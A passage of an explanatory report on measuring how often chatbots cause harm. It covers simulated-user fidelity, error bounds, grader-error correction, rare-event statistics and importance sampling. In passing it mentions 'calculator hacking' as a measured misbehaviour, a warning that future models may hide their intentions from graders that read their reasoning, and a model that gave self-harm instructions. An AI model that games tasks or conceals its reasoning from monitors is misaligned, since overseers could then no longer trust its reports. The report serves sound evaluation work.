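|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seshadri and colleagues, all US participants | 54.8% | 50.0% | 1.1× | Too good |
| Seshadri and colleagues, African American Vernacular English speakers | 60.6% | 50.0% | 1.2× | Too good |
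| Zhou and colleagues (Carnegie Mellon), most lenient simulator | 36.4% | 22.2% | 1.6× | Too good |
| Kantharuban and Mueller, least accurate simulator | 39% | about 93% | 2.4× | Too bad |
| Bean and colleagues, naming a condition | over 65.5% | 39.3% | about 1.7× | Too good |
| Bean and colleagues, choosing care | over 55.8% | 42.7% | about 1.3× | Too good |

When general-purpose assistants play ordinary users, the chatbot's measured failure rate is mostly too low. It is more likely to be too high when the simulator struggles to play its part, as the specialised models did on τ-bench. An evaluator therefore needs to know how each simulator compares with real people before correcting its failure rates, and can't just raise them all by, say, half.

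The failures in the table are very common, which limits how far a simulation can overestimate them. These factor errors are therefore less reassuring than they may seem beside the median error of about 1.5× in OpenAI's replay forecasts. If a chatbot fails 39% of the time, a simulation can overestimate that rate by at most about 2.6×, because the rate can't exceed 100%. A misbehaviour that occurs five times in 100,000 replies has no such practical limit, so a simulation could easily be wrong about its rate by a factor of ten or more, and none of these studies would reveal it.

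### Whether rankings survive

Simulated users might rank chatbots correctly even if the failure rates they produce are wrong, but the τ-bench studies can't test this because each had people talk to only one agent. Kantharuban and Mueller say it remains to be shown whether more accurate success rates lead to more accurate rankings.

SimulatorArena provides some evidence that rankings from simulated users match those from real users, and the study of damaged simulated users by Zhou and colleagues at UCLA and Arena provides more. Besides testing fidelity measures, they had six simulators talk to the same nine agents. For each simulator, they ranked the agents by how satisfied the simulated users seemed, then compared that ranking with one based on about 1,000 real sessions per agent.

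The SimulatorArena method ranked the agents best, with a Kendall correlation of 0.67, which means it put about 30 of the 36 possible pairs in the right order. The simulator with the best overall score in the study resembled real users more closely, both as a population and individually, but its correlation was only 0.44, or about 26 pairs. The same language model judged satisfaction in the real and simulated sessions, so any mistakes it made in both could have increased the agreement between them.

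One pair of conversations shows how a simulation can miss a difference between agents. The simulated user wanted a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. One agent produced both images, while the other only wrote prompts for the user to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

Rankings can also be wrong when chatbots differ in how well they handle behaviour that simulated users rarely show. Suppose chatbot A fails on 10% of clear requests and 50% of vague ones, while chatbot B fails on 15% and 30%. If 90% of simulated requests are clear, A appears better, failing on 14% of requests overall against B's 16.5%. If only half of real requests are clear, B is better, at 22.5% against 30%. Simulated rankings are therefore more trustworthy when the gap between two chatbots is large and there is no particular reason to think that one copes better with unclear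 or difficult users.

### From failed tasks to harm

A chatbot can fail a task without causing harm, and τ-bench does not measure whether customers think the task failed. In the Carnegie Mellon study, people considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark counted as failures. Some had probably found another acceptable solution, while others may not have noticed that the agent had changed the wrong order. Wrong answers in the Oxford trial were closer to real danger. Two participants described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o, which told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. But the participants were not ill, and someone in severe pain might have described the symptoms differently or ignored the advice.

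It isn't clear that simulated users would also make chatbots look too good in tests of harm, though their habit of volunteering information probably would. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) finds that simulated users often behave more cautiously than people, which would also make a system look safer. In one test, real people revealed more personal information when given more control over it, while some simulated users revealed less. The study concludes that current simulations are not reliable enough to estimate the size of such effects.

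Other differences could make a chatbot look more harmful than it is. Huang notes that real WildChat users are more likely to leave after a chatbot challenges them, but simulated users rarely leave. If a chatbot correctly disputes a delusion, a real user may end the conversation, while a simulated one keeps arguing and gives the chatbot more chances to back down.

The age of the chatbots is another reason for caution. Seshadri and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, as do the models in the Oxford trial and SimulatorArena's human conversations. The newest agent in the two τ-bench studies with people is GPT-5.2. Current chatbots may be better at asking for missing information, which could narrow the gap between results for real and simulated users. Newer simulators won't necessarily help, because Zhou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon found that, outside the GPT series, more capable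 models were not reliably better at playing users.

No published study appears to compare a harm rate from simulated users with the rate in a chatbot's real traffic. The UCLA and Arena study comes closest because it uses real sessions, but it measures satisfaction with finished work. OpenAI has run preliminary experiments with simulated further turns but has given no figures for them. It could fill this gap by checking simulated users against real traffic, as it did with replay.

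## How do errors in the user model change the reported rate?

No published study has measured how much simulated users distort a harm rate, but evaluators can calculate how large the distortion could be. The harm rate in deployment is the average of the chatbot's failure rates on each kind of request, weighted by each kind's share of traffic. A user model can get these shares wrong. It can also change the failure rates if simulated users make the same requests as real people but in different ways.

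### The error formula and its limit

Start with the shares. Let *p* be the real share of one kind of request, *q* its share in the user model, and *f* the chatbot's conditional failure rate on it. The evaluator reports the sum of *q* × *f*, while the true rate is the sum of *p* × *f*. The difference is

$$\text{error} = \sum_i q_i f_i - \sum_i p_i f_i = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\, f_i$$

Both sets of shares add up to one, so any share that the user model wrongly gives to some kinds of request must come from others. Statisticians call the total share in the wrong place the total variation distance:

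$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left| q_i - p_i \right|$$

The sum includes each misplaced request twice, once where it is missing and once where it is surplus, which is why the formula halves it. The error is greatest when all the misplaced traffic moves between the kind of request that fails most often and the kind that fails least often. Therefore

$$\left|\text{error}\right| \le TV \times (f_{\max} - f_{\min})$$

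The invented chatbot fails on 0.01% of everyday requests, 0.5% of sensitive ones and 10% of high-risk ones, and its true rate is about 34 failures per 100,000 turns. If the user model replaces the high-risk requests, which are only 0.1% of traffic, with everyday ones, the reported rate falls to 24 per 100,000, which is 29% too low.

The error of 9.99 per 100,000 is the largest that any user model with the same total variation distance could produce. The distance is 0.1% and the failure rates span 9.99 percentage points, so the error cannot exceed 0.1% × 9.99%, or 9.99 per 100,000.

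Most errors in the user model change the reported rate by less than the limit. The evaluator who gave each kind of request a weight of one third assigned 64% of the traffic to the wrong kinds, so the limit was 6.4 percentage points. The actual error was about 3.5 points.

The limit also doesn't account for how far the reported rate can fall. If 1% of traffic is in the wrong category, the formula allows an error of 100 per 100,000 in either direction. A user model could overestimate by that much if it turned 1% of traffic from everyday into high-risk requests, which would raise the reported rate to 134, too high by a factor of 3.9. But it can't remove more high-risk requests than exist. At worst, it would turn all of them, and some sensitive ones, into everyday requests, which would lower the rate to 20, too low by a factor of 1.7.

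Some errors in the user model don't affect the reported rate. For example, if the model contains too many requests for recipes and too few for travel tips, but the chatbot fails equally often on both, the rate stays the same.

The limit is an absolute number, so it matters more when the true rate is low. Littlewood and Strigini (1997) warned in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, written for the European Space Agency's suppliers, that an inaccuracy too small to undermine a predicted failure rate of one in 1,000 could ruin a prediction of one in a million. An error of 10 per 100,000 is a tenth of the first rate and a hundred times the second. The same error would be trivial for the customer-service tasks on which an agent failed with more than a third of people, but it would be about twice the rate at which GPT-5.4 produced disallowed extremist content, which was 4.6 times per 100,000 replies.

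### Wrong shares

Wrong shares are the easiest mistake to repair. An evaluator who later learns the real shares can put them into the formula without running new tests. Littlewood and Strigini recommend the same calculation for software that moves to a new environment, provided its failure rate in each mode of operation stays the same. They also note that someone who knows the failure rates but not the shares can still calculate a range. For the invented chatbot, that range runs from 0.01% to 10%, too wide to be of much use.

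A simulated population can have the right share of each trait and still combine the traits wrongly. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a program that handles hospital patients. If 45% of patients are male and 10% are pregnant, a test generator that draws the two traits independently will make 4.5% of its patients pregnant men.

Drawing each simulated user's age, mood and request separately can make the estimated harm rate wrong even when each trait is as common in the simulation as in real traffic. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's traffic comes from teenagers and 1% is about extreme dieting, and the chatbot fails in 20% of cases where a teenager asks about extreme dieting but almost never otherwise. If the evaluator draws age and subject independently, these cases make up 0.1% of the simulation, and the estimated rate is about 20 per 100,000. If half of the real requests about extreme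 dieting come from teenagers, the true rate is about 100 per 100,000, five times the estimate.

### Missing groups

Reweighting can't repair a user model that leaves a group out entirely, because the evaluator has no failure rate for that group. The rate for the rest of the traffic may be perfectly accurate and still be wrong for the whole. If *m* is the missing share of traffic and the chatbot fails *k* times as often there as elsewhere, then

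$$\text{true rate} = \text{reported rate} \times (1 - m + mk)$$

The correction is small unless the missing traffic is plentiful or much riskier than the rest. If 5% of traffic is missing and fails at the same rate as the rest, the reported rate is correct. If it fails ten times as often, the true rate is 1.45 times the reported one. When the user model omits the invented chatbot's high-risk requests, the missing share, *m*, is only 0.1%, but those requests fail more than 400 times as often as the rest, a ratio denoted by *k*.

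Evaluators can often estimate *m*, because a company knows what share of its traffic it excludes from its logs (for example, ChatGPT's Temporary Chats or conversations with attached files). *k* is harder to estimate, and people outside the company can do little more than try several values and see how the rate changes.

New products also create groups that are missing from the user model. Littlewood and Strigini observe that people find unforeseen uses for new functions, and that adding a function can change how often they use the old ones. Once a chatbot can send emails, users may ask it to harass someone by email, a request that appears in no earlier log. They may also ask it less often to draft messages for them to send.

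### Wrong behaviour within a group

A user model can have every share right and still produce the wrong failure rates. Let *g* be the chatbot's failure rate with simulated users of some kind, and *f* its rate with real users of the same kind. The total error then splits into two parts:

$$\sum_i q_i g_i - \sum_i p_i f_i = \underbrace{\sum_i (q_i - p_i)\, f_i}_{\text{wrong shares}} + \underbrace{\sum_i q_i\,(g_i - f_i)}_{\text{wrong behaviour}}$$

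Suppose the sensitive requests to the invented chatbot are questions about symptoms. One real person in five mentions everything relevant, and the chatbot then fails only 0.1% of the time. The others leave something out, and it fails 0.6% of the time, so its overall failure rate on these questions is 0.5%. If simulated patients volunteered every symptom, that rate would drop to 0.1%, and the chatbot's reported rate would fall from 34 to 23 per 100,000. This error is larger than the one from leaving out all the high-risk requests, and comparing topics would not reveal it. The Oxford medical trial found a gap in the same direction, with simulated patients naming a relevant condition far more often than real people did.

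An evaluator could remove this error by dividing the group further, into people who mention everything and people who don't. The error would then come from the simulation having 100% of the first kind instead of 20%, which reweighting would fix. But reweighting works only if the evaluator knows which behaviour matters and how common it is among real people, and has some simulated users who leave things out.

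### Users who do not react as people would

Each reply in a conversation influences the next message, so a user model also has to get people's reactions right. Mistakes in these reactions build up from turn to turn.

Suppose that at each turn, a chatbot has a 5% chance of endorsing a user's false belief. Suppose also that 30% of real users leave after each reply that doesn't endorse it, while simulated users always stay.

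Suppose instead that everyone stays, but real users build on an endorsement, so the next reply has an 80% chance of also being bad. After a good reply, the chance of a bad one returns to 5%. The simulated users ignore what the chatbot writes, so the chance stays at 5%. The table shows both cases.

| Length of test | At least one bad reply, simulated users who never leave | At least one bad reply, real users who may leave | Bad replies per 100 conversations, simulated users who ignore them | Bad replies per 100 conversations, real users who build on them |
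|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 turn | 5% | 5% | 5 | 5 |
| 5 turns | 23% | 13% | 25 | 54 |
| 10 turns | 40% | 15% | 50 | 143 |
| 20 turns | 64% | 15% | 100 | 340 |

Both simulations give exactly the right rate after one turn, but after 20 turns the first overstates it about fourfold and the second understates it by a factor of more than three. An evaluator who checks only the simulated users' opening messages would therefore find no error in either simulation.

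Engineers who test control systems for factories have a similar choice. They can feed a new control system sensor readings recorded while the old one was running the plant, or connect it to a simulated plant that responds to its commands. Littlewood and Strigini note that recorded readings are realistic but stop being representative if the new system would have steered the plant differently. A simulated plant may respond wrongly. In chatbot testing, replay has the same weakness as recorded readings, and simulated users, like the simulated plant, may respond wrongly. People are harder to simulate than a plant, however, because a plant obeys known physical laws.

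### Errors that cancel

These errors can partly cancel out, so a nearly correct rate is weak evidence of a good user model. Suppose a simulation of the invented chatbot leaves out the high-risk requests but makes sensitive users push so hard that the chatbot fails them twice as often as it fails real people. The missing requests lower the reported rate by 10 per 100,000, and the excessive pushing raises it by 14.5. The simulation then reports about 39 per 100,000, only 13% above the true rate of 34.

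The agreement between the simulated and true rates may not last. If the next version of the chatbot fails on 20% of high-risk requests instead of 10%, the true rate rises to 44, but the simulation still gives 39 because it contains no such requests. An evaluator who trusted the simulation because it had matched the true rate before would conclude that the rate had not changed. Errors cancelled in a similar way for the speakers of Standard American English in the study by Seshadri and colleagues.

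The best protections against this are to check the rate for each group as well as the total, and to check the same simulation against two or more chatbots that fail in different ways.

### Grader error

Even a perfect user model gives the wrong rate if the grader mislabels replies. A grader's accuracy has two measures: sensitivity, the share of bad replies it labels as bad, and specificity, the share of acceptable replies it labels as acceptable.

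If a grader with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity checks 100,000 replies, of which 34 are bad, it correctly flags about 31 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the acceptable replies, or about 100. The reported rate is therefore about 131 per 100,000, nearly four times the true rate, and about three quarters of the flagged replies are acceptable.

Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, described the same problem in medicine, where the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how many have a disease. They gave a correction, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive in a few steps. Let *r* be the true rate, *r\** the rate according to the grader, *α* the sensitivity and *β* the specificity. The grader's rate consists of the bad replies it catches and the acceptable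 ones it wrongly flags:

$$r^* = \alpha r + (1-\beta)(1-r)$$

Collecting the terms that contain *r* gives

$$r^* = r(\alpha + \beta - 1) + (1-\beta)$$

and solving for *r* gives the correction:

$$r = \frac{r^* + \beta - 1}{\alpha + \beta - 1}$$

For the example, this is (0.00131 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ 0.899, or about 34 per 100,000.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to language models that grade other models. It shows that an uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate is below a threshold, and too low when it is above. For the grader in the example, the threshold is about 1%. The misbehaviour rates that OpenAI measured for GPT-5.4 were all below 0.4%, so a grader like this one would have overstated them all.

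The correction works only if the evaluator knows the specificity very precisely. If the specificity were 99.95% instead of 99.9%, a graded rate of 131 per 100,000 would mean a true rate of 90, not 34. If the evaluator assumed 99.86%, the formula would give a negative rate. Edwards and colleagues explain that an impossible result like this means the assumed accuracy doesn't fit the data, for instance because researchers measured it on a different population.

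To measure specificity, people have to label some acceptable replies by hand and see how many the grader flags. When bad replies are rare, the uncertainty this adds to the corrected rate is approximately

$$\text{standard error} \approx \frac{1}{\alpha+\beta-1}\sqrt{\frac{\beta(1-\beta)}{m}}$$

where *m* is the number of acceptable replies that people have labelled. With 10,000 of them, the grader in the example would flag about ten, give or take three, and the standard error would be 35 per 100,000. That is as large as the rate itself. Reducing it to a tenth of the rate would take about a million labels. By contrast, 100 labelled bad replies would measure the sensitivity well enough to leave an uncertainty of only about 3% of the rate. Lee and colleagues propose a way of dividing a fixed number of human labels to make the final estimate as precise as possible, and for rare misbehaviour nearly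 all of them should go to acceptable replies.

An HIV study that Edwards and colleagues use as an example shows how much correcting for test errors can reduce precision. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The correction lowered this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arose because specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

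Having people check the replies that the grader flags is usually cheaper. In the example, they would read 131 replies and confirm 31. Dividing by the sensitivity of 90% gives 34 per 100,000, and the evaluator doesn't need to know the specificity. Similarly, Littlewood and Strigini could accept a small number of false alarms in software testing because a person looks into each one. False alarms do much more damage when the grader's rate is published without human checks.

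OpenAI's graders must have a specificity above 99.9% in at least some categories. GPT-5.4's observed rate for extremist content was 4.6 per 100,000, including any false alarms, so the grader can't have wrongly flagged many more than 5 in 100,000 acceptable replies. The limit is much looser for fabricated facts, because the observed rate was 322 per 100,000 and all of those flags could have been false alarms.

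### Grader error in forecasts and comparisons

A grader's false alarms can make a forecast look more accurate than it is. Suppose a replay predicts a true rate of 10 per 100,000 and the real rate is 34, an error of 3.4×. If the grader in the example labels both sets of replies, the measured rates are 109 and 131, and the error appears to be only 1.2×. Using the same grader before and after a release, as OpenAI did, makes the measurements consistent, but the comparison can't reveal mistakes the grader makes both times.

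Comparisons between models can be wrong if the grader's accuracy changes. The correction for grader error stays valid when bad replies become more or less common, as Lee and colleagues point out, but only if the grader recognises them as well as before. Suppose a new model fails as often as the old one, but more subtly, so that the grader's sensitivity falls from 90% to 45%. An evaluator who corrects the new rate with the old sensitivity would get 17 per 100,000 instead of 34 and wrongly report that the failure rate had halved.

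*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a grader's accuracy can vary greatly depending on which model it is grading. The paper measures accuracy as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for a grader no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology exam questions, it scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. Using a single correction for grader error for two models could confidently rank the better model below the worse one. On mathematics questions, the difference in the grader's accuracy was small enough to be due to chance.

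Fiedler recommends measuring the grader's accuracy separately for each model before trusting a comparison between models. This matters most for misaligned behaviour, because OpenAI's graders rely on the model's written reasoning, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions.

### Where OpenAI's forecast errors came from

Williams and colleagues could separate one part of the user model's error from another source of error, because they had real conversations with GPT-5.4 as well as the older ones behind their forecasts. They compared three rates in each category: the forecast, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from conversations with GPT-5.2; a second simulation, in which it answered messages from its own conversations; and the real rate. The ratios multiply:

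$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{real rate}} = \underbrace{\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{second simulation}}}_{\text{prefix error}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{second simulation}}{\text{real rate}}}_{\text{environment error}}$$

The prefix error comes from using old conversations in place of new ones. The environment error comes from differences between the simulation and the product, such as a search tool that returns different results. This error would remain even if the user model were perfect.

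With a perfect environment, the worst forecast in any category would have been off by about 2.5× instead of 21×, so flaws in the environment alone must have made the forecast rate for calculator hacking at least eight times too low. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies through a different system from the one that serves the public. They have since corrected this.

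The two errors can also offset each other. If using old conversations doubles a forecast and the environment halves it, the forecast will be exactly right. Fixing only the environment would then make the forecast worse, so a developer who improves a simulation should expect forecasts for some categories to become less accurate for a time.

The 2.5× figure is the best available measurement of the error from a slightly outdated user model. The GPT-5.2 conversations dated from 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 and the GPT-5.4 conversations from 12 to 26 March, a gap of six to 15 weeks. Williams and colleagues sampled from the whole earlier period to cover more kinds of use. They later found signs that sampling only the most recent weeks might have been better, but changes to the product's instructions during that period make this uncertain.

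The prefix error includes wrong shares, differences in how people write and some of the effect of users' reactions. It can't include the effect of missing groups, because the same exclusions applied to both sets of conversations. It also doesn't include grader error, because the same graders labelled all the replies. The true error from the user model could therefore be larger than 2.5× for all ChatGPT traffic.

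These results suggest that an evaluator who replays recent logs should improve the environment first. That doesn't extend to an evaluator who invents a simulated population, because they start with far less accurate shares than OpenAI had.

### Wrong profiles in software testing

Software engineers have studied a similar problem since at least the 1990s. In *Sensitivity of field failure intensity to operational profile errors* (1994), Musa studied errors in the operational profile, his description of how people use a program. According to Littlewood and Strigini, a wrong profile can in theory make a reliability estimate take any value between 0 and 1. Some researchers held that the errors likely in practice would have little effect on the estimate, but Littlewood and Strigini thought there was too little experience for a tester to know in advance which errors were safe.

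Two case studies of reliability-growth models reached different conclusions about the effect of errors in the operational profile. These models predict a program's future failure rate from the lengthening intervals between failures as testers find faults and programmers fix them. In *Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational profile errors vs testing accuracy*, Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella (1996) used a system whose faults they already knew, so they could compare the predictions with its actual reliability under various profiles. Errors in the profile did not greatly affect the predictions, though this depended on how accurately the system had been tested.

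In *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*, Chen, Mathur and Rego generated random diagrams of how programs might run and introduced errors into the profiles. They found that errors in the reliability estimates grew nonlinearly with errors in the profiles, and called for more robust models.

In the error formula for chatbots, by contrast, moving twice as much traffic from one kind of request to another doubles the error. The difference probably arises because testers in a reliability-growth study fix faults as they go. A wrong profile affects which faults they find and fix, as well as how they weight the remaining failures. The chatbot formula assumes that the chatbot stays the same throughout the test. If a developer retrains the chatbot on failures from a simulation, a wrong user model affects the chatbot's failure rates as well as how they are weighted.

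The limit on the error probably also explains the robust results. Once testers have removed most faults from every part of a program, every part has a low failure rate, so the overall rate depends little on which parts people use. The wide gaps between OpenAI's stress-test scores and its forecasts for ordinary traffic show that chatbots are far from this condition, so their harm rates depend heavily on the mix of requests.

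Estimates of how often rare functions are used are especially sensitive to errors in the user model. Kamavaram and Goševa-Popstojanova (2003), in *Sensitivity of Software Usage to Changes in the Operational Profile*, modeled programs as chains of components with a probability for each step between them, and calculated how much changes in those probabilities could alter the use of each component. In one example, use of a component that made up 36% of the program's steps could change by at most 0.9 times its original level. For a component that made up 7%, the limit was 6.5 times. When the researchers replaced occasional buyers with heavy ones in an online shop, the payment page was far more sensitive than the browsing and search pages. They point out that rarely used components often handle critical tasks, such as recovering from errors. The equivalent for a chatbot would be conversations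 about suicide or psychosis, which are rare but account for much of the possible harm.

Weyns and Runeson (2007), in *Sensitivity of Software System Reliability to Usage Profile Changes*, used a similar model to calculate how uncertainty about a usage profile affects the uncertainty of the predicted reliability. An evaluator could do the same for a chatbot by giving each share of traffic a range instead of a single value and reporting the resulting range of rates. Weyns and Runeson's method covers many independent changes at once. An earlier version, in *Sensitivity of system reliability to usage profile changes* (2005), could also find the largest effect of a single change.

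Errors in a user model change the reported rate much more when they share a direction than when they are independent. If a model has 100 groups and the error in each typically shifts the overall rate by 1 per 100,000 in an independent, random direction, most of the errors cancel and the total is typically about 10 per 100,000. If they all shift the rate in the same direction, the total is about 100 per 100,000. Errors are closer to independent in a sample of real conversations that is slightly off in many unrelated ways. When simulated users are all too patient and too forthcoming, the errors mostly share a direction, and adding more groups to the simulation won't make them cancel.

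## How can very rare harms be counted?

Some of the worst harms, such as a chatbot encouraging suicide, may occur only once in millions of conversations. Most tests cover thousands, so they can miss these failures entirely, even with a perfect user model. Evaluators can learn more from each test by choosing inputs that are likely to cause failures and correcting for that choice afterwards. The correction requires knowing how common those inputs are in real traffic.

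### What a sample without failures proves

If a chatbot fails in a share *p* of its conversations, the chance that *N* randomly chosen conversations contain no failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

By the statistical rule of three, an evaluator who finds no failures in a million conversations can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 per million.

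A sample of 1 million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. Yet at ChatGPT's 2025 volume of 2.6 billion messages a day, a failure that occurs once in 10 million messages would happen about 260 times a day.

The rule gives an upper limit, not an estimate, and here the limit is 30 times the true rate. Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, warns that the rule can make such side effects seem more common than they are.

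The guide also applies the rule to subgroups, where the limit is much looser. If 0.1% of the million conversations come from people in a mental-health crisis, the sample contains only 1,000 such conversations. The chatbot could fail these people up to 0.3% of the time without the evaluator seeing a single case.

The rule also assumes that the grader catches every failure and that the conversations are independent. If the grader misses half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/*N*. If a million messages come from 20,000 people and the failures cluster in a few people's chats, the number of independent chances to see a failure is closer to 20,000 than to a million.

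The largest sample that Williams and colleagues used for one model, about 700,000 conversations, gives a limit of roughly 4 per million. Measuring a rate precisely takes far more data than setting a limit. The relative standard error, which is the typical chance error as a share of the rate, is about one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures. An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, or 10 million tests if the rate is one in 100,000. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure.

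### Testing risky groups more heavily

In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides traffic into groups, decides how many tests each group gets, and weights the results by the groups' real shares:

$$\text{estimated rate} = \sum_i w_i \times \frac{\text{failures in group } i}{\text{tests in group } i}$$

Testing a risky group more doesn't inflate the estimate, because the group's weight *w* doesn't depend on how many tests it gets. For a fixed total number of tests, the chance error is smallest when the number in each group is proportional to $w_i\sqrt{f_i(1-f_i)}$, where *f* is the group's failure rate. The table applies this to 10,000 conversations with the invented chatbot, whose true rate is 34 failures per 100,000.

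| Kind of request | Tests, plain random sample | Tests, best allocation | Expected failures, best allocation | Each failure adds to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 9,700 | 8,053 | 0.8 | 12 per 100,000 |
| Sensitive | 290 | 1,698 | 8.5 | 1.7 per 100,000 |
| High-risk | 10 | 249 | 24.9 | 0.4 per 100,000 |

A plain random sample would contain about 3.4 failures, giving a relative standard error of about 54%. The best allocation reduces this to about 35%. A plain sample would need about 24,000 conversations to match that, so stratifying cuts the number of conversations needed by a little over half.

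The gain is modest because everyday requests cause more than a quarter of all failures, and testing the other groups more heavily doesn't find those failures. Even if the sensitive and high-risk groups produce exactly the expected number of failures, the estimate will be 24 per 100,000 with no everyday failure in the sample, 37 with one and 49 with two. Moving more tests away from everyday requests would increase the error. If each group got a third of the tests, the error would be about 50%, hardly better than with a plain sample.

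If everyday requests never failed, the best allocation would reduce the error from 64% to about 10%. If only high-risk requests failed, using all 10,000 tests on them would reduce it from 100% to 3%. A plain sample would need about 1,100 times as many conversations for the same precision. When all failures fall in one group, testing only that group reduces the number of conversations needed by a factor of 1/[*w*(1 − *f*)], where *w* is the group's share of conversations and *f* is its failure rate. The reduction is largest when the group is rare.

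These savings depend on knowing that the chatbot doesn't fail in the other groups. To show with 95% confidence that everyday requests add less than 1 failure per 100,000 conversations to the overall rate, an evaluator would need about 290,000 everyday conversations without a failure.

### Are failures concentrated in inputs that evaluators can recognise?

Importance sampling extends the idea from groups to single inputs. The evaluator draws inputs from a distribution *q*, in which inputs likely to cause failures are more common than in the real distribution *p*, and weights each failure by *p*/*q*. If an input is 50 times as common in the test as in real traffic, each failure on it counts as one fiftieth of a failure.

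Kim and colleagues used this method to measure how often three small models get school maths problems wrong. They wrote templates with about 100,000 variants each, changing the names and numbers, and treated every variant as equally likely. They started with a random sample of variants, identified which names and numbers appeared in the failures, and then drew those more often, repeating the process several times. They also kept drawing some samples from the full set of variants so that no single failure would get an enormous weight.

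Failures were highly concentrated. On one template, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came from variants with the fraction 2/7. In the best case, importance sampling needed 156 times fewer runs than plain sampling.

The gain also depended on how many errors were random. The researchers took a majority vote over several answers to each problem, which removes random errors and leaves consistent ones. For one model, the gain grew from 3.7 times with four answers to 16.4 times with 16.

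Chatbot harms may be harder to find. Transluce trains language models to search for ordinary-seeming prompts that trigger a specified behaviour. When the behaviour is rare, the search has few examples to learn from, so the lab also samples from a second model that produces it more readily, and uses those samples to calculate a lower limit on how likely the tested model is to produce it. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a public catalogue from the same lab, describes over 1,300 patterns of prompts that lead six open-weight models to behave unexpectedly. For instance, when a user asked for a ritual to seal a friendship, Nemotron 3 Ultra gave detailed instructions for self-harm.

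A topic classifier would probably have classed that request as everyday. If many severe failures begin with requests like this, concentrating tests on recognisably risky groups will miss them. The catalogue can't show how many do, because it contains only prompts that a search found. It gives the failure rate for each pattern, from 1% of replies to nearly all of them, but not how often people send such prompts.

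### Forecasting the worst queries from a small test

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same message may get a safe reply one time and a harmful one the next. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. Even if all 1,000 queries in a test get safe replies, some were more likely than others to get a harmful one. The researchers use the highest elicitation probabilities in the test to forecast the highest one among many more queries.

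They first convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Let *Q*(*n*) be the score that only one query in *n* reaches. The method assumes that, among the highest scores, this relationship is a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b$$

The researchers estimate *a* and *b* from the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to larger values of *n*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample tends towards one of three distributions, and the line is straight for one of them, the Gumbel distribution. The choice of the Gumbel rests partly on an analogy with how models improve during training, so the method depends heavily on its test results.

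Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor, which is three quarters in this invented example.

| Only one query in this many does as badly | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | Forecast |

For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries asking for dangerous information on each of 19 chemical and biological topics. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without generating any replies.

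The forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was wrong by 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The straight-line method underestimated the risk, which gives developers false reassurance, 34% of the time and the bell curve 72%.

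Forecasts that are off by an average factor of 50 would be useless for most purposes, but the error may have no practical effect here because the probability of one exact sentence can be so tiny. In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, the researchers sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a keyword from the dangerous instructions. The forecasts for the worst query were off by an average factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, they also correctly predicted whether that query would succeed more than half the time.

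Each forecast relies on ten scores, so it is sensitive to which queries are in the test. The experiments also extrapolate to at most 1,000 times the number of test queries, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion would require extrapolating to a million times as many.

All the queries in the main experiment were attempts to get dangerous information, so the result is a forecast for 100,000 such attempts, not ordinary messages. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* adds that the straight line may reflect differences between the prompts in a dataset more than variation in a model's replies in one situation. If so, a different set of prompts could have a different line. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. They suggest meeting this assumption by using past traffic or a small public trial, but note that attackers may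 change their queries in response to the model.

### Rare replies to a single query

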